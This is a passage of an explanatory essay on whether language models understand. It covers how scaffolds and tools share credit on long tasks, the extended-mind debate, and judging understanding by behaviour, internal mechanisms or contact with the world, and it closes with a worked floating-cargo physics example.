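Results from 2026 suggest that better models still benefit from scaffolds on long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D worlds in which one mechanical event has to set off the next. On one group of tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 got sharply worse at around five steps without a scaffold. In Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, it declined more gradually, much like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without a scaffold. By 13 steps, both of these setups had fallen to about a fifth of their short-task scores. Adding a scaffold and switching to GPT-6 Astra each slowed the decline, and doing both, with GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, slowed it most.

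*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 leading models, with the same setup, on 77 long command-line tasks from 13 fields. It attributes much of the difficulty to keeping up productive work, preserving progress and turning partial solutions into finished ones. A scaffold can take over some of this work by saving notes or by running the checks before it accepts an answer.

These comparisons don't assign each part a fixed share of the credit. On the 13-disk puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 scored zero without an interpreter, and an interpreter does nothing without a model, but together they succeeded every time. We can't say what percentage of that success belongs to the model, just as we can't say what percentage of a field's area comes from its length. We can still ask what changes when we swap one part and keep the other.

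### Is a model with its tools one thinker?

Philosophers debated a similar question about people long before today's language models. Andy Clark, who had argued in a paper with Josefa Toribio that some problems need internal representations, published *The Extended Mind* with David Chalmers in 1998. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who also wants to go, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. They conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it plays the same role in his life as memory does in Inga's.

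Their general principle is that we should count a process outside the head as thinking if we would count it as thinking inside the head. They count Otto's notebook as part of his mind partly because he always has it with him, consults it easily, trusts what it says, and wrote each entry because he had accepted it at the time. A library doesn't usually meet these conditions for its readers.

A language model's written reasoning meets most of these conditions more fully than the notebook does. The model wrote it, relies on it and reads it at every step. The weights don't change while the model works, so only the text carries over from one token to the next, along with stored calculations that the model could redo from the text. An interpreter is a less clear case, because the model calls it only sometimes and other people built most of it. But if a model always had one available and routinely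 relied on it, Clark and Chalmers's principle would favour including it.

In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject applying the principle to notebooks. They argue that a process doesn't become part of thinking merely because it is closely connected to a thinker. They also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while marks in a notebook mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them. Robert Rupert's *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) defends the more modest view that thinking depends heavily on the surroundings but happens inside the organism. He adds that human memory has quirks that notebooks don't share, such as interference between old and new associations.

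The model gets credit for different things under these views. On Clark and Chalmers's view, when DeepSeek-R1 solves 13 disks with Python, the thinker is the combined system, and it worked out all 8,191 moves. The model alone is then like Otto without his notebook, and testing it without tools measures a damaged version of the thinker. Awkwardly, this view also implies that moving the same weights from one scaffold to another would produce a different thinker.

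On Rupert's view, the model deserves credit for writing the right program and for knowing when to use one, as a human programmer would, but not for the moves. Adams and Aizawa would agree about the moves, but they also require thoughts to have meaning in their own right, which could exclude the model too. If its internal states mean something only because people interpret its text, then the model fails this requirement, as the notebook does.

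I would credit the model for what it supplies, whichever view is right about the boundary. The Python interpreter contains no solution to the Tower of Hanoi until the model writes one. If a weak model passed each question to a stronger model and copied the reply, it would be like Block's two-way radio, whose sensible answers come from the person at the other end. Many tools fall between these cases. A search engine may return a fact that the model needs for its own argument, or it may return the whole answer, and readers often can't tell which from the final text alone.

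## How to judge whether a language model understands

Knowing how much of an answer a model supplied does not settle whether it understood the question. People who disagree about this tend to use different standards. Some judge by the system's behaviour, some by the processing that produces that behaviour, and some by how the system is connected to the world its words describe.

### Judging by behaviour

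In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) defend the most generous verdict, that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs, desires and plans. They leave aside whether it is conscious. They start from the everyday observation that when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells us that it is Paris. They then argue that one mental ability implies others. In their view, anything that understands a question knows what the words mean, and anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and therefore has beliefs. Answering is also an action, and actions come with intentions and goals.

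Michael Dummett's remark about robots that behave like speakers suggests that the right behaviour is all there is to knowing a language. Cappelen and Dever claim only that such behaviour is strong evidence of understanding, just as finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is strong evidence that he is the murderer, although he could be innocent. In their view, Block's lookup machine and Searle's Chinese room show only that evidence of understanding could mislead us, which we already knew. Pelczar is closer to Dummett, arguing in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever internal structure supports it.

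Cappelen and Dever trust the observation because people are so good at telling which things have minds. They estimate that we are right well over 99% of the time, since we almost never think a refrigerator has beliefs or treat a neighbour as an object. Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist fooled people only briefly. A company vice-president who didn't know he was typing to it called the exchange ridiculous after four replies.

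Our record of recognising minds comes from a time when almost nothing but people could hold a conversation. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it will produce the signs we use to recognise a mind whether or not it has one. Similarly, finding Jones with a knife is much weaker evidence of murder if he is acting in a murder mystery. Cappelen and Dever consider a related worry, that we detect people rather than minds, and answer that we also attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But writers decide that their creatures have minds, so these cases can't show that our judgement is reliable. Their better reply is that a sceptic has to name something that people have and language models lack, and show that understanding depends on it.

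Cappelen and Dever argue that odd mistakes alone don't meet that demand, because children and adults make them too. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a boat too small for all of them. Given a version with a boat big enough for everything, ChatGPT still produced a complicated series of crossings. When Cappelen and Dever told it to read the puzzle carefully, it put everything in the boat. They compare ChatGPT to an inattentive student who answers the question he expected.

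### How far behavioural tests now go

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) have since measured such lapses systematically in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 136 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, and three close variants of each, for a total of 544 prompts. On a single try, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers. On this measure the same five averaged 86%.

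Small differences between models on one try became large when all sixteen tries had to be correct. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 97.8% to 91.2% on one try and by 92.4% to 63.0% on all sixteen. The best models still got all sixteen right more often than they would have if their errors fell at random. With random errors, a model that was right 97% of the time would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The errors were concentrated in a few places instead. When one of the 12 best models failed on any version of a question, it usually failed on just one and got the other three right every time.

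A missing ability doesn't easily explain this pattern, since a model that couldn't count objects should fail the sister questions too. Carelessness alone doesn't seem to explain it either, because about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial question. Something about particular prompts makes models fail at tasks they can otherwise do. About 73% of wrong answers were errors in reading a picture. In another 8%, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, as ChatGPT did with the farmer's boat.

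The scores don't show how often models fail at easy questions in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed. The comparison with people is also incomplete. People working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the basic questions right, after the researchers had dropped the questions that more than one person in four missed. Nobody gave people the sixteen-answer test, so we don't know whether they would beat 86%. People also accepted false premises. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty.

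*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, describes a different gap, between explaining a concept and using it. A few exam questions can show whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in limited, familiar ways. A student who can explain a rhyme scheme, for example, can nearly always follow it. Mancoridis and colleagues found that language models often fail to use concepts they explain correctly. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, but filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers found similar failures with concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and named them after the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

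Those models are now well behind the best ones, and *Humanity's First Exam* did not repeat the test, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains. The argument doesn't depend on the figures, though. If a model's mistakes don't resemble ours, a good score on a human exam is weaker evidence of understanding than the same score from a person. Cappelen and Dever would draw a milder conclusion. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people reason badly in predictable ways, nobody decided that people have no minds, and the results taught us how human minds work. That reply is a better defense of the claim that a model has some sort of mind than of the claim that it understands rhyme.

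### Judging by what happens inside

People who judge understanding by internal organisation count a correct answer only if the right kind of process produced it, which is Block's psychologism applied to understanding. Language models are far too small to be Block's machine, and Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the models also write text that appears nowhere in their training data. A subtler sceptic says that models succeed on cases close to their training examples but can't be trusted on others. Test scores can't settle this, because a model may be right for the wrong reasons, or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

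Millière and Buckner therefore ask whether a model represents the facts that its answer depends on. In their view, a representation must carry information that the system uses, as the cart's memory switch did, and it must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represented whatever triggers it, the frog could never mistake a bee for a fly. To say that the frog made a mistake, we need to know what the state is for, which depends on evolution in a frog and on training in a language model.

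A proposed test can distinguish a mistaken representation from a missing ability. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check whether its internal record marks the subject as plural. If so, they change the record to singular and leave everything else alone. If the model then writes the correct verb, it probably knew the rule but had applied it to a false belief about the sentence, or at least to a false record.

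Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, two of the researchers who found the map inside the random-walk taxi network, propose three degrees of understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). A model has conceptual understanding if it has an internal feature that connects the different ways a thing can appear. It understands the state of the world if it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it has replaced separate facts with one mechanism that generates them. They think language models show something like all three, but in a form very unlike ours, because several mechanisms often work on the same problem in parallel, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku used two processes to add 36 and 59.

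A language model can contain a general mechanism that does not always determine its answer. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that language models contain a general circuit for syllogisms, which other parts of the model can override when the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. Similarly, people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion.

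Cappelen and Dever object that finding a mechanism is neither sufficient nor necessary for finding a thought. Researchers may call a unit a snout detector because they see a dog's snout in the image that excites it most, but that label comes from them. If a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, you would not be thinking about Argentina. To show that finding a mechanism isn't necessary, they imagine a speaker who builds sentences with quick shortcuts, while a grammar module elsewhere in the brain occasionally checks and corrects them. They say that this speaker follows the rules of grammar, although someone who watched the brain during speech would find only shortcuts. The checker could even be a linguist whom the speaker consults.

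Interventions answer much of the first point. If altering the supposed snout unit changes how the network classifies pictures with snouts but not other pictures, the label predicts something that the picture alone did not. The Argentina pattern would fail this test, because disturbing it wouldn't lead anyone to talk about Buenos Aires. The second point is harder to answer, because it is partly a dispute over what counts as following a rule. But shortcuts corrected for one range of cases may fail outside it, and a general mechanism is less likely to. Looking inside a model can therefore help predict which new questions it will get right, however we define understanding.

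### Judging by contact with the world

Some people argue that a model might have orderly internal processing and still not know what its words are about. Anyone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would only go from symbols to more symbols. The psychologist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised the same objection to language models by imagining a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to predict what one English speaker will reply to another, without ever having seen anything they talk about.

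Cappelen and Dever answer that people also talk about things they have never encountered. Nobody alive has seen Plato, but we can refer to him because other people's use of the name connects us to him. The text that trains a language model connects it in the same way. Bender and Koller's octopus couldn't pick out the things its words refer to, but plenty of competent speakers can't do that either. Cappelen and Dever are also more certain that ChatGPT can tell us something about Paris than they are of any theory of how words get their meaning, so they conclude that ChatGPT meets whatever condition the correct theory sets. This argument won't persuade people who lack that certainty, including Bender and Koller.

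An internal state may not represent Paris just because a chain of speakers connects it to Paris. Training to predict the next word gives a model's internal states the function of tracking text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière, as reported by Millière and Buckner, argue that later training can give those states the function of tracking the world, because it rewards answers that people judge to be factually accurate. On that account, a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world.

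In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define an intelligent agent as one that has goals, predicts, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict from text alone, but that the other three need an environment that responds consistently to what the agent does. That environment need not be physical. They imagine a language model that works on the internet, keeps notes in files, writes its own tools, and has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It could try selling code fixes or small programs, see which earns more, and do more of that.

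Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. Their main evidence is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. Ma and Narayanan reply that this doesn't make a body necessary. Staying alive is a hard goal in a demanding environment, and a digital environment could in principle be as demanding.

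The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they define embodiment differently. For Ma and Narayanan, it means being present in physical space. Fellous and colleagues include simulated systems if they sense and act on their surroundings, keep an identity over time and, in general, have a body with physical constraints. A simulated animal would therefore meet their definition but not Ma and Narayanan's. The internet agent is a borderline case, since it gets feedback and keeps notes but has nothing much like a body. *LLMs and the ZPD* (Wallis, 2026) emphasizes the relationship between an agent and its environment more than the body, which both papers could accept.

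How much a body matters may also depend on what is being understood. Eppe and Oudeyer (2021) point out in *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* that the meanings of many words relate what a human body can do to the effects of doing it. A system without such a body would have great difficulty understanding those words as we do, but it wouldn't necessarily have the same difficulty with prime numbers.

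Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* that meaningful thought depends on how a system interprets its inputs, not on contact with the world. They say a brain in a vat could have meaningful thoughts if it treated its sensations as coming from outside and tried to explain them with a model of an external world. In their view, language models fail this condition because they don't treat text as something that somebody meant. That is a claim about what happens inside a model, so it needs the same kind of evidence as other claims about internal representations, but the paper supports it mostly by argument.

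### One physics problem, judged three ways

Suppose we ask a model a standard physics question. A boat floating in a swimming pool carries a 78-kilogram iron anvil, and someone throws the anvil overboard. Does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? The model correctly says that it falls. In the boat, the anvil displaces its own weight of water, 78 litres, but on the bottom of the pool it displaces only its own volume, about 10 litres.

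We then change the cargo in the question to a 78-kilogram log. A log floats, so it pushes aside 78 litres of water whether it is in the boat or in the pool, and the level doesn't change. The model answers that the level falls and repeats its explanation about sunken objects.

| Standard | What the two answers show so far | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model can answer the question but not reliably | Many versions, many times each |
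| Internal organisation | Very little, since either answer could come from several processes | Find the model's record of whether the cargo floats, and change it |
| Contact with the world | Very little, since both questions are only text | Let the model throw things into real or simulated water |

Someone who judges by behaviour would vary the cargo, repeat each question, and ask the model which objects would lower the water level. If the error disappears when we tell the model to read carefully, it was probably a slip, as with the farmer's boat. If the model fails with every floating cargo, it knows the answer for heavy objects but doesn't understand floating. Cappelen and Dever compare such choices to hiring a safecracker who fails at his first safe. If he can open every mechanical lock but no fingerprint lock, we should credit him with the narrower skill, because it helps us predict which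 safes he can open. If he failed because his drill slipped, the narrower description doesn't help.

Researchers who look inside the model can distinguish between different causes of the same wrong answer. The model may have wrongly recorded that the log sinks. If researchers change the record to "floats" and the answer changes to "stays the same", the model had the principle and applied it to a wrong fact. Or the model may have correctly recorded that the log floats. If changing this record, for the log and for other cargo, never affects its answers, it probably recalled the answer to the familiar question. In that case, its correct answer about the anvil doesn't show understanding either. A third possibility is that a general mechanism was producing the correct answer but the recalled one overrode it, as with the syllogisms. Researchers could test this by suppressing the recalled answer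 and seeing how the model answers instead.

These two ways of judging can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. A model with the right principle but a poor record of its cargo looks worse from outside than from inside, while a model with many special cases looks better from outside until the questions go beyond those cases. More varied questions narrow this second gap, because a model needs more special cases to answer them but can keep using the same principle.

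Even a model that passes all these tests might not satisfy someone who requires contact with the world. Ma and Narayanan would want to see it act in a consistent environment, which could be a simulated pool, and learn from the result. If the model predicts that the log will lower the water level and the gauge doesn't move, it should revise its prediction for the next log. Fellous and colleagues would also want it to remember this the following week without rereading its notes. Oved and colleagues would care most about how it explains a surprise. A model that treats the gauge as measuring a real pool might suspect a stuck needle or a leak. Cappelen and Dever would require none of this, because the model learned from text written by people who have thrown things out of boats.
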